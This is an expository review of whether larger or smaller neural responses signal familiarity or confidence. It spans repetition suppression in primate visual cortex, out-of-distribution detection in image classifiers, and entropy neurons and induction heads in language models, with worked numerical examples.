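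Suppose one patch of cortex responds more strongly to a left tilt and another to a right tilt. An unexpected left tilt evokes responses of 12 in the first patch and 10 in the second. If expectation changes these to 11 and 7, the total falls from 22 to 18, but the difference grows from 2 to 4. With the same amount of noise, this larger difference makes the tilt easier to identify, even though the total response is weaker.

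The total could have fallen just as far without any gain in clarity, so only the pattern of activity could indicate certainty here. If both responses fell by 2, to 10 and 8, the total would again be 18, but the difference would still be 2.

By contrast, *Prediction error and repetition suppression have distinct effects on neural representations* reports that EEG activity distinguished the tilt of unexpected gratings more selectively than that of expected ones. Repetition lowered the overall response without changing this selectivity. Therefore, neither fewer signs of surprise nor a weaker response to a repeated grating meant a clearer representation.

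Feuerriegel, Vogels and Kovács (2021), in *Evaluating the evidence for expectation suppression in the visual system*, question whether expectation suppression is as common as many studies imply. They describe several other influences that can look like it, including surprise. If the responses to expected, neutral and unexpected stimuli are 9, 9 and 11, surprise has raised the response by 2 and expectation has not lowered it. Without the neutral stimulus, researchers could not distinguish this from suppression. Unexpected stimuli may also attract more attention, and rare stimuli may be more novel.

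Repetition is another confound, because a stimulus that appears often has usually appeared recently. *Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Show No Surprise Response to Deviants* (Kaliukhovich and Vogels, 2014) used sequences with one common and one rare picture. Adaptation alone can make the response to a common picture weaker than the response to a rare one, and the neurons showed no additional response to surprise.

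After considering these influences, Feuerriegel, Vogels and Kovács found good evidence for expectation suppression only in a subset of experiments in which subjects had learned sequences for weeks. *Repetition suppression* describes an experiment on learned sequences in which neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex responded more strongly when a picture broke the rules the monkeys had learned. The evidence was inconsistent when subjects had learned the odds in only one or two sessions. Expectation may therefore reliably weaken the response only after long training, whereas repetition can weaken it after a single earlier showing.

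*Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception*, a 2020 review, argues that repetition suppression, the reduced neural response to a repeated stimulus, is weak evidence for predictive coding on its own because adaptation explains it equally well. Researchers have to show that expectation causes the reduction. Anyone who interprets a reduced response to a repeat as a sign of certainty has to show the same thing.

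### Response size as a memory signal

The brain might use repetition suppression, whatever its cause, to recognise things it has seen before. *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex* (Meyer and Rust, 2018) tested this with two monkeys. They saw each image twice, with varying numbers of other images in between, and reported each time whether it was new or familiar. Each session contained roughly 300 to 500 images. Over 27 sessions, the researchers recorded from 799 sites, each picking up one neuron or a small group.

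Meyer and Rust found that a weighted sum of neural activity, which gave some neurons more influence than others, predicted how the monkeys forgot images over time and the pattern of their reaction times better than an unweighted sum did. The unweighted sum represents the simplest hypothesis, that the brain adds up all the activity and treats a low total as a sign of familiarity. The memory signal took the form of repetition suppression, but it predicted behaviour only when the researchers combined it across the most sensitive neurons.

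Total firing can be a poor measure of repetition. Suppose the firing of each of ten neurons varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 3, and repetition lowers the firing of two of them by 4 each. The total falls by 8, but its standard deviation is about 9.5, so many repeats are hard to detect. The sum of those two neurons' firing also falls by 8, and its standard deviation is only about 4.2.

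Response size also depends on which image the animal sees. Some images are easier for both humans and monkeys to remember. *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues, 2019) found that the more memorable images evoked larger overall responses in monkeys performing a visual memory task. It also found a similar relationship in the higher layers of artificial networks trained to classify objects.

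Differences in memorability can therefore mislead a simple rule that judges familiarity by response size. Suppose a memorable image evokes a response of 12 when new and 10.5 when repeated, while a forgettable image evokes 9 and then 8. Repetition lowers both responses, but a rule that treats every response below 10 as familiar would classify the repeated memorable image as new and the new forgettable image as familiar. A large response could mean that an image is new or that people and monkeys will later recognise it easily.

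Lowering an image's contrast, the difference between its light and dark areas, weakens the neural response and can similarly be mistaken for repetition. In *Pinpointing the neural signatures of single-exposure visual recognition memory*, Mehrpour, Meyer and colleagues (2021) had monkeys judge whether images were new or repeated while ignoring changes in contrast. The monkeys largely succeeded, but a decoder based on total firing could not distinguish repeated images from images with lower contrast. When the researchers corrected the total for contrast, it predicted the monkeys' behaviour well.

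Suppose a high-contrast image evokes a response of 10 when new and 9 when repeated, and a low-contrast image evokes 9 when new. A response of 9 could then come from either the repeated high-contrast image or the new low-contrast one. Dividing it by the response expected from a new image at the same contrast gives 0.9 for the repeated image and 1.0 for the new one. Mehrpour and colleagues use the term "sensory referenced suppression" for this reduction relative to the response the image would evoke if it were new.

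The correction requires information that the raw magnitude does not contain. To infer familiarity from the magnitude, researchers have to know the contrast and allow for differences between images, including memorability. To infer certainty, they would also have to show that certainty increases with familiarity.

### Measuring confidence directly

Few researchers have measured suppression and the subject's confidence in the same experiment. The students in Kovács and colleagues' study looked for differences in size, and the monkeys in Vinken and colleagues' study chose between "same" and "different". Neither task measured how sure the subjects were. The monkeys' bias towards the more likely answer shows that they had learned the odds, but an animal can favour one answer and still be unsure of it.

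Reaction times are only indirect evidence of confidence. People often answer faster when they are confident, and Meyer and Rust could partly predict their monkeys' reaction times from neural activity. But repetition also speeds up responses through priming, so a fast response to a repeat doesn't necessarily indicate greater confidence.

Rutishauser and colleagues (2015) did collect confidence ratings, but they studied memory neurons outside the visual cortex. In *Representation of retrieval confidence by single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, they recorded from the hippocampus and the amygdala, two structures deep in the brain, while neurosurgical patients judged whether they had seen pictures before and rated their confidence. The activity of some neurons reflected both the familiarity of a picture and the patient's confidence in the judgement.

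Confidence that a picture is old differs from confidence about what it shows. A patient may be certain of having seen a blurred photograph before and still not know what is in it. Even for memory judgements, a familiarity signal should change steadily from pictures the patient confidently calls new, through doubtful cases, to those confidently called old, while a confidence signal should be high at both ends and low in the middle.

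Researchers could make a similar comparison in the visual cortex by varying repetition and expectation separately, and asking people what each picture shows and how sure they are. Pictures too blurred to recognise even on a second viewing would be especially useful, because the repeated picture would be familiar but people would still be unsure what it showed. If the response to the repeated picture still shrank by the usual amount, greater certainty about its content could not be the reason.

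## Image classifiers: larger activations on familiar classes

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" and "train", that it learned from labelled examples. Its later layers often respond more strongly to pictures from those classes than to pictures of anything else, which is the reverse of repetition suppression.

The two effects involve different kinds of familiarity. An ordinary classifier keeps its weights fixed after training and stores nothing about earlier pictures, so it produces the same activations each time it receives a given photograph. Its activations can therefore be affected by familiarity from training but not by repetition in context.

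### Why training favours large activations

Researchers call the units in a classifier's last hidden layer features, because each responds to some pattern in the picture. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of the features:

logit = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

where z₁ to zₙ are the features' activations and w₁ to wₙ are the weights for that class. Many networks also add a constant. Suppose the class "dog" has a weight of 1 for a fur feature and a muzzle feature. A clear photograph of a dog activates both at 3, so the dog logit is 6. A sofa with a woolly blanket activates only the fur feature, at 1, so the logit is 1. Training has to raise the logit of the right class above the others, and one way to do so is to make that class's features respond more strongly to its pictures.

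A classifier's features carry evidence to the logits, so training can reduce the loss by strengthening them. In predictive coding, by contrast, error units respond less as predictions improve, and some learning rules for familiarity memory also lower activity for familiar inputs.

The scale of the logits also affects output confidence, but not the answer. If the network adds no constants, doubling every feature in the earlier example doubles the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Halving every feature instead lowers it to 0.51.

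Training favours logits with a larger scale. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the right class. If the first class is the right one, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.02. A network can therefore scale up its logits to keep reducing its loss on a picture it already classifies correctly.

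Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its activations shrank during training, but pictures from the trained classes still had larger activation norms than other pictures. The pressure towards larger logits therefore can't fully explain why familiar classes produce larger activations.

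### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues reported that a well-trained classifier's largest logit could be used to detect new classes as well as specialised methods could. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argued in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the largest logit falls on new classes mainly because familiar features are absent, rather than because the network detects something new. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise dogs and trains may have no feature for the shape of a sofa, but its largest logit would still be low for a picture of a sofa because the picture shows little fur and no wheels.

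The first test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network was trained on six of the classes and then shown pictures from all ten. On average, about 10 features had activations above 1 for the six known classes, compared with about 6 for the four new ones. The new classes also activated fewer features at every other threshold except the lowest. Their smaller norms therefore went with fewer strongly active features.

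The missing features might have belonged to the background rather than the object. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL, a set of photographs in which people have marked the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. Only 3,794 of the photographs were suitable, so they added about 295,000 pictures of matching classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

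They then blurred the object in each photograph of a known class while leaving its outline and the background intact. They called a feature a presence feature if its activity fell, because it had responded to something in the object, and an absence feature if its activity rose. An absence feature might, for example, become active when a picture contains no wheels. A feature's effect on a class's logit depends on whether its weight for that class is positive or negative.

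| Type of feature | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: blurring lowers its activity | Blurring lowers the logit | Blurring raises the logit |
| Absence: blurring raises its activity | Blurring raises the logit | Blurring lowers the logit |

If images of new classes lack familiar features, they should lower the logit much as blurring does, mostly through presence features with positive weights and absence features with negative weights. One held-out photograph had the smallest top logit of all. Compared with typical pictures of the class the network chose for it, presence features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.23 and absence features with negative weights by 1.11. The other two types together lowered it by only 0.18.

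Across all 857 photographs from new classes, presence features with positive weights accounted for almost all the variation in the score. In some of these photographs, those features were more active than in typical pictures of the class the network chose, and the network was then worse at detecting that the object was new.

These experiments show what lowers the largest logit, but not whether that logit tracks familiarity or confidence. If a person found neither fur nor a muzzle in a picture, the lack of these familiar features would be a good reason to doubt that it showed a dog.

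Blurring the known objects helps to separate confidence from familiarity. The AUROC for telling known classes from new ones was 0.67 when all the photographs were clear, but 0.54 when the known objects were blurred. Dietterich and Guyer count this as a weakness, because hidden objects get low scores just as new ones do. But a confidence signal should be low in both cases. Even though the network trained on many dogs, its confidence should be low when a dog is hardly visible. Here the logit reflects the visible evidence rather than the network's experience with the class. A heavily blurred picture may itself be unfamiliar, though, so the test does not rule out familiarity with the picture's details.

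The largest logit also differs from output confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, even though the largest logit is 10 higher. In Dietterich and Guyer's two ImageNet tests, the largest logit had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.73, compared with 0.79 and 0.72 for the largest probability. The overall level of the logits thus seems to contain a little information about familiarity that softmax removes.

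In another experiment, training on more classes improved the score. When a network learned ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the AUROC for ten new classes was 0.76. When the network also learned the remaining 80 classes, the AUROC rose to 0.89, although the score still used only the logits of the original ten. The average activation on known classes rose from 0.34 to 0.51, which Dietterich and Guyer attribute to the cross-entropy loss, since it requires a very high logit for the right class. Activations on the new classes also rose but remained smaller than those on the known classes.

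### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues gave a different explanation. They proved that the L1 norm of a hidden layer can equal the largest logit of a simple classifier within the network. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, rather than the length of the vector.

The proof first writes the network's logits as weighted sums of the activations in the chosen hidden layer. It then replaces each positive weight with +1 and every other weight with −1. These simplified weights define the hidden classifier. Suppose a layer has activations of 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the weights for "dog" are 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 and −0.2. The simplified weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the hidden classifier's dog logit is

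3 + 2 − 0 − 0 = 5.

The L1 norm is also 5. The two are equal because every active unit has a positive weight for "dog" and every inactive unit has a negative one. No other class can have a higher hidden logit, because the sum can't exceed the norm, whatever the signs.

If the signs match less well, the norm and the hidden logit separate. With a negative second weight, the dog logit would be 3 − 2 = 1, while the norm would still be 5. Park and colleagues prove that the gap cannot exceed

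A × D,

where A is the largest activation and D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two patterns of signs. One mismatch gives a D of 2, because +1 and −1 differ by 2. In the example, the limit is 3 × 2 = 6 and the actual gap is 4.

The researchers trained a network with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10 to test how well the conditions hold. As training progressed, the hidden classifiers became more accurate, the signs matched more closely, and the gap between the norm and the hidden logit shrank. The norm therefore came to resemble a measure of confidence on the classes the network was learning.

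The proof concludes that unfamiliar pictures have smaller norms under the further assumption that the hidden classifier gives them sufficiently low logits and the possible gap is small. Park and colleagues cite earlier theory to support low confidence on such pictures, but that theory has its own conditions. Their proof shows how low confidence can produce a small norm, but it does not guarantee that an unfamiliar picture will produce low confidence or a small norm.

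### One quantity or two?

The familiarity hypothesis and the hidden-classifier proof can describe the same activity. When a clear picture of a dog activates many familiar dog features, those features make both the norm large and the hidden classifier confident. The two accounts conflict only if an input can be familiar without the classifier being confident, or the reverse.

For example, a network might have one dog feature and one train feature. Each class has a weight of 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, and the hidden classifier turns these weights into +1 and −1.

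| Picture | Activations (dog, train) | L1 norm | Largest hidden logit | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Blurred dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Dog beside a train | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |

Blurring the picture of the single dog lowers all three measures. A picture of a dog beside a train has twice the norm of the clear dog picture, because the norm rises with the amount of familiar material. But the network cannot choose between the two classes, and the hidden classifier's largest logit falls to zero. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof requires the signs to match and here they don't.

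Photographs with several objects would be a good test of what the norm tracks, but Dietterich and Guyer excluded them from their PASCAL experiment because each picture needed a single class label. Their experiment therefore contained few cases in which familiar features supported competing answers.

Another experiment by Park and colleagues shows that exposure to pictures alone does not enlarge the norm. They trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 pictures but varied the labels. Networks trained with random labels learned to produce larger norms for those pictures than for unfamiliar ones, but networks trained with the same label for every picture did not. Learning random labels required the network to tell the pictures apart, while learning a single label did not.

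However, the larger norms extended to new pictures of the same kinds of object only when the training labels grouped related pictures together, not when the labels were random. The norm in the random-label network thus reflected answers memorised for particular pictures. Those answers were unrelated to what the pictures showed, so a large norm could not be evidence of knowledge about their content.

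### Fewer active units

The norm's usefulness also varied between networks. In two networks trained on ImageNet, Park and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.58 for telling ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar ones. The plain norm did little better than guessing in the second network, where they measured it in a hidden layer of an additional block at the end.

Park and colleagues improved the result by dividing the L1 norm by the number of active units. With ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, this gives the average activation of the active units. Suppose a familiar picture activates two of eight units at 4 each, and an unfamiliar picture activates all eight at 1 each. Both have an L1 norm of 8, but the average is 4 for the familiar picture and 1 for the unfamiliar one. The inverse participation ratio is also higher for the familiar picture, at 0.5 versus 0.125.

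The division raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.92 in the second network but barely changed it in the first, where it fell from 0.87 to 0.86. In a further test of the second network with seven unfamiliar collections, the number of active units alone had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.60 for the plain norm. The main sign of familiarity in that layer was therefore fewer active units rather than greater total activity.

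This result can be consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which familiar pictures activated more features, because the two studies used different thresholds. Dietterich and Guyer counted features above a threshold such as 1, while Park and colleagues counted every unit above zero. A familiar picture can activate more units strongly while leaving more of the others silent. Its response is then both stronger and concentrated in fewer units, and a norm alone may not capture the concentration.

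### Why stronger evidence can justify confidence

If larger activations represent more evidence, a network might be right to become more confident as its activations grow. People's confidence also depends on the strength of the evidence, but they tend to give more weight to evidence for their chosen answer than to evidence against it. Psychologists call this the positive evidence bias, and Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) argue in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* that it can be rational.

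They consider an observer who receives noisy evidence about several possible answers. If all answers are equally likely beforehand, the probability of answer a is

P(a) = e^(μxₐ) / (e^(μx₁) + e^(μx₂) + … + e^(μxₖ)),

where each x is the evidence for one answer, k is the number of answers and μ is the observer's sensitivity. This is the softmax function with μ setting the scale. In the examples below, μ is 1.

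With only two possible answers, confidence depends only on the difference in evidence between them. Evidence of 2 and 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, and so does evidence of 4 and 3. If the observer also considers eight other answers, each with evidence of 0, confidence is 0.41 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. Confidence is higher in the second case because stronger evidence for the two leading answers makes the other eight less plausible.

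Adding alternatives also makes evidence for the chosen answer more influential than evidence for any single rival. If there are ten answers and all nine rivals have evidence of 0, a small change in the evidence for the chosen answer affects confidence nine times as much as the same change for one rival. This follows from how probability is calculated and doesn't require the observer to be biased.

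An ImageNet classifier usually chooses among 1,000 classes, so the same reasoning can justify greater confidence when its features respond strongly. This supports magnitude as a cue to confidence, with two limits. First, Kozyra and colleagues analyse the evidence for each answer, not the norm of a layer. Stronger evidence for a rival answer also raises the norm but lowers confidence in the chosen one. Second, their calculation assumes that one of the listed answers is true. A classifier that can only answer dog, boat or train relies on this assumption even when the picture shows a sofa.

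A network can also be more confident without being more accurate. Kozyra and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and to estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared two conditions with different levels of contrast and noise, which they chose so that accuracy was 55% in both. A positive evidence bias would therefore appear as higher confidence with the stronger signal, despite equal accuracy. They varied the number of digits from two to ten and report that this kind of change can produce the bias and alter its strength.

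### High confidence far from the training data

Some networks produce large activations for inputs unlike any in their training data. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel value by ten multiplies every activation and logit by ten. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 20, 10 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99995. The scaling adds no evidence about what the picture shows, because the pixels' relative values are unchanged.

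Constants usually only delay this effect. If the pixel values keep growing in the same proportions, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and every logit then changes at a steady rate. Unless two or more logits tie for the fastest growth, one outgrows the rest and the probability of its class approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) describes this problem. In such cases, activation magnitude rises with output confidence, but neither is a sign that the input is familiar or the prediction is correct.

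Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, instead found small feature norms on unfamiliar inputs. As features shrink, the logits move towards the constants that the network adds to them, and the picture has less influence on the prediction. Both results can hold, because the 2019 problem concerns inputs that move ever further in one direction, whereas ordinary photographs have a fixed range of pixel values. An unfamiliar photograph may lack the patterns that strongly activate the network.

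A person can also design a meaningless image that contains those patterns. In *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced unrecognisable images that networks classified with high confidence. A plausible explanation under the familiarity hypothesis is that an image can activate the features of a class without looking like a member of that class to a person. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that small, deliberate changes to a picture could similarly raise a known class's logit and cause the detector to miss a new object.

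Even an unaltered photograph can have this effect if it shows a familiar object beside a new one. The familiar object raises the largest logit, and the detector misses the new object. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately.

### New classes that resemble known ones

A new class can also share many features with a known one. A network trained on dogs but not wolves will detect fur, ears and a muzzle in a photograph of a wolf. Its large activations correctly indicate that these features are present, but they don't show that "dog" is the wrong answer.

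In Dietterich and Guyer's ImageNet experiments, the AUROC of the largest logit was 0.82 for an easier set of new classes and 0.73 for a harder one. Later networks also had difficulty separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet. They set each detector to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures and measured how many unfamiliar pictures it also accepted. Detectors using the largest logit accepted an average of 62% of the pictures in the two collections closest to ImageNet and 49% over all five collections, which implies about 40% for the other three.

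A network can be good at telling known classes apart and still mistake new classes for them. One of the better networks classified 87.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but using its largest logit as the test, it accepted 41.5% of the unfamiliar pictures in the two closest collections as familiar.

### Unfamiliar photographs with larger norms

The failures so far involve unfamiliar inputs whose activations are too large for a detector to reject. Müller and Hein found the more basic problem that unfamiliar photographs often had larger norms than ImageNet pictures, whether or not the network had been pretrained on a larger dataset. They suggest that earlier studies found the opposite mainly because those studies used simple networks with very long training.

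The main example was NINCO, a collection of natural photographs from which researchers had removed pictures of ImageNet classes. Many of these photographs had larger norms than ImageNet pictures, while artificial noise images tended to have smaller ones. A rule that classifies images with small norms as unfamiliar could detect the noise and still accept the photographs.

Norms can also be small because an image contains little variation. Müller and Hein note that black or single-colour images often produce little activity. The size of the response therefore reflects both familiarity and the strength of the visual signal, as it did for low-contrast images in the monkey experiments.

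Norms also varied widely between familiar classes, and between pictures of the same class, in SwinV2-B, a network that classified 87.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Suppose the typical norm is 10 for one known class and 20 for another, and an unfamiliar picture has a norm of 15. A single threshold low enough to accept both classes would also accept the unfamiliar picture. The network would need different thresholds for different classes, or another measure.

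Müller and Hein studied these differences because they interfere with detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance. Such a detector measures how far a picture's activation vector is from the average vector of each known class, adjusting for the usual variation in each direction. It rejects the picture as unfamiliar if even the nearest average is far away. In SwinV2-B, small norms produced small distances whether or not the picture was familiar. The detector therefore tended to accept pictures with small norms, whereas a detector based on the norm itself would reject them.

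To test the effect directly, the researchers changed the norms of the activation vectors for NINCO pictures while keeping their directions fixed. The distance detector rejected every NINCO picture when they doubled the norms and accepted nearly all of them when they halved the norms.

They then divided every activation vector by its length before calculating the distance, so that only direction mattered. This improved the detector in 41 of the 44 networks and lowered the average share of unfamiliar pictures it accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. Direction alone can therefore be a better guide to familiarity than direction and magnitude combined in this way. Magnitude may still contain information about familiarity that the original distance used badly.

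The results also weaken one argument for the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the largest logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit gives most weight to features relevant to its class. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.88 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.60. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, however, even the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted only 42.5% of unfamiliar pictures, while the largest logit accepted 49.0%. The logit's advantage therefore depends on the network and the test, so it is not general evidence that networks detect only the absence of familiar features.

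### The attenuation hypothesis

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why logits miss new classes. To recognise a class, a network gives small weights to features that matter mainly for other classes, which attenuates their effect on the class's logit. But an unfamiliar picture may activate these features in unusual ways, and the small weights then hide the evidence that it is unfamiliar.

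Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1, 0.1 and 0. A familiar dog has activations of 4, 0 and 0, while an unfamiliar animal has activations of 3, 10 and 6. Both have a dog logit of 4:

familiar dog: 4 × 1 + 0 × 0.1 + 0 × 0 = 4

unfamiliar animal: 3 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0 = 4.

The two pictures are indistinguishable by their logits, although their activation vectors are very different. The unfamiliar animal's vector has the larger norm, about 12 compared with 4. This reverses the pattern in the CIFAR-10 experiments but resembles the one Müller and Hein found in NINCO.

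Under both hypotheses, logits depend mainly on familiar features, but the hypotheses differ on what else the layer contains. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that a network may be unable to represent variation that was absent from its training data. If so, a new object mostly leaves features inactive, and better detection requires better features. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, the existing features already contain useful signs of novelty, which the class weights suppress. Mahalanobis++ succeeds with unchanged networks, which fits this second view, at least when the new pictures still activate the features in an unusual pattern.

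An earlier method, PostMax, used some of this information by dividing the largest logit by the feature norm. In the example, that gives 1 for the familiar dog and about 0.33 for the unfamiliar animal. The method works if unfamiliar pictures have larger norms. If their norms are smaller, as in many earlier experiments, the division raises their scores, making them look more familiar. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that neither pattern is consistent enough for a general rule, partly because norms differ so much between known classes.

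Their own method, COSTARR, compares each picture with the average for its predicted class. It joins two lists of numbers, the features before weighting and the same features after multiplication by the class weights. It then measures the cosine between this combined vector and the class average. The cosine depends on direction but not on length. The final score is

score = L × (1 + cosine) / 2,

where L is the largest logit after the method has rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. Magnitude can still affect the score through the logit, but a large logit is not enough if the pattern of features is unlike the class average.

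For one ImageNet class, the average logit was similar for familiar pictures (8.96) and for the unfamiliar NINCO pictures that the network most confidently assigned to that class (8.14). The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 for the familiar pictures and 0.37 for the unfamiliar ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that COSTARR outperformed earlier methods across five types of network and worked best when it used the features both before and after weighting.

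The COSTARR paper interprets the score as an approximate probability that the picture belongs to a known class and that the network has chosen the right one. If the network mistakes a familiar dog for a boat, COSTARR compares the picture with the average boat and tends to give it a low score. This can help a user who only wants to reject likely errors. But a low score does not distinguish something new from something familiar that the network has misclassified.

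## Language models reading repeated text

A language model's weights are fixed after training, like an image classifier's, but its activations at each token also depend on the tokens before it. A passage can therefore produce different activations the second time it appears in a prompt, so repeating a passage is the closest equivalent to showing a person the same picture twice.

Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention. For each token, an attention head compares vectors to compute a score for that token and each earlier one. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head returns a weighted sum of information from these tokens. GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, has 12 heads in each layer.

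When a transformer reads a passage a second time, any change in its response must come from the earlier tokens or the passage's new position in the prompt, because its units do not tire. The change also need not wear off. Habituation, the gradual weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, relies on a memory that fades, whereas a transformer's dependence on context has no built-in decay with distance, as *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) points out.

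### Induction

Suppose a prompt contains the random letters Q X V M and, much later, Q X V. A model can predict M again by finding the earlier V and copying the letter that followed it. This is induction, and the attention heads that do it are called induction heads. At the second V, an induction head puts most of its attention weight on the earlier M and raises the probability of another M. This requires the vector at the earlier M to already contain the information that V came before it, which heads in earlier layers can supply.

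*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) reports induction heads in many layers of GPT-2 Small. Both people and the model predicted a text more accurately when they had seen it before, but the model improved much faster and reached higher accuracy.

Induction matches tokens rather than meanings, so it can make even repeated nonsense predictable. The following cases show how confidence can therefore differ from both kinds of familiarity.

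| Text | Training familiarity | Contextual repetition | Expected output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous verse, first showing | High | No | High |
| Random letters, first showing | Low | No | Low |
| Random letters, second showing | Low | Yes | High |
| Q X V, after Q X V M and Q X V K | Low | Yes | Split between M and K |

A signal of training familiarity should stay low both times the random letters appear. Signals of confidence and contextual repetition should both rise the second time. Only the last case distinguishes confidence from contextual repetition, because the letters are repeated but the context gives no good reason to predict M over K or K over M.

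### Neurons that lower confidence

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) made 100 prompts, each a 100-token passage of ordinary web text repeated once. GPT-2 Small's entropy and prediction loss fell considerably on the second copy, but one neuron in the last layer became more active and partly counteracted the fall in entropy. When the researchers capped this neuron's activity at its average on the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to a further 70%.

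This neuron is one of six "entropy neurons" that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. Entropy neurons have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. Instead, they act through the final normalisation, which rescales the last hidden state before the model turns it into logits. In simplified form,

logits = W × (h − m) / s,

where h is the hidden state, m is the mean of its entries, s is their standard deviation and W is the matrix that produces the logits. In GPT-2 Small, h has 768 entries and W turns them into 50,257 logits. W almost completely ignores about a dozen directions in h, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output adds to s without adding to the logits, so the normalisation shrinks every logit by the same factor.

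Suppose the entries of h average zero, its length is 3 and the logits are 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to h, in a direction that W maps to zero. The length becomes 5, so normalisation multiplies the logits by 3/5, giving 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.72, but the order of the options stays the same.

In this example, a larger norm goes with lower confidence. Doubling the whole hidden state would not change confidence, as it would in a classifier without normalisation, because s would double too. Researchers therefore cannot infer much about confidence from the norm of a transformer's last hidden state unless they also know which directions contribute to it.

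To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured the effect on the loss, both with the normalisation free to adjust and with its scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed removed much of the entropy neurons' effect but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Rescaling explained about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

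The researchers also tested whether induction caused the neuron's extra activity. They forced selected attention heads to attend only to the first token of the prompt, which prevented those heads from using the earlier copy. Disabling one induction head greatly reduced the neuron's activity, and disabling two more brought it close to its first-pass level. The increase therefore came from induction and not simply from the passage's later position.

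The intervention shows that the neuron reduces the model's confidence. From recordings alone, it could easily be mistaken for a source of confidence, because it is more active on the second pass, when the model is more confident. Not all entropy neurons reduce confidence on repeated text, since capping two of the others slightly raised entropy.

Training may favour such a neuron because cross-entropy loss is high for confident mistakes. Suppose the neuron lowers the probability of a correct prediction from 0.99 to 0.90, which adds about 0.10 to the loss. Suppose also that when the prediction is wrong, the neuron raises the probability of the right token from 0.0001 to 0.001, which reduces the loss by 2.3. The neuron then lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging and also found it outside their duplicated passages.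 In one web text, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss.

It is unclear whether the neuron responds to repetition or to confidence more generally. The "otherapy" example suggests that it responds to confidence more generally, but Stolfo and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that entropy neurons respond to an internal signal that induction has occurred.

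They also found token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training data. These neurons also affected entropy on the duplicated passages. In Pythia 410M, an openly released research model, predictions were closer to these frequencies when entropy was high. An uncertain model may therefore favour common tokens, so the familiarity of the predicted words is a poor guide to confidence.

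### A repeated token mistaken for the first

Entropy neurons enlarge the hidden state just before the output. The hidden state can grow much more in the early layers when a prompt repeats a single token hundreds of times. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this growth to the way transformers treat the first token of a prompt.

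Many attention heads give the first token a large share of their weight, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when no other token is useful to a head, the weight goes to the sink.

LLaMA-2 creates the attention sink in two steps. Heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself, and the resulting attention output marks it as the first. A few neurons in an early layer then respond to this mark by adding very large values, known as massive activations, to the token's hidden state. Later layers attend strongly to this enlarged state.

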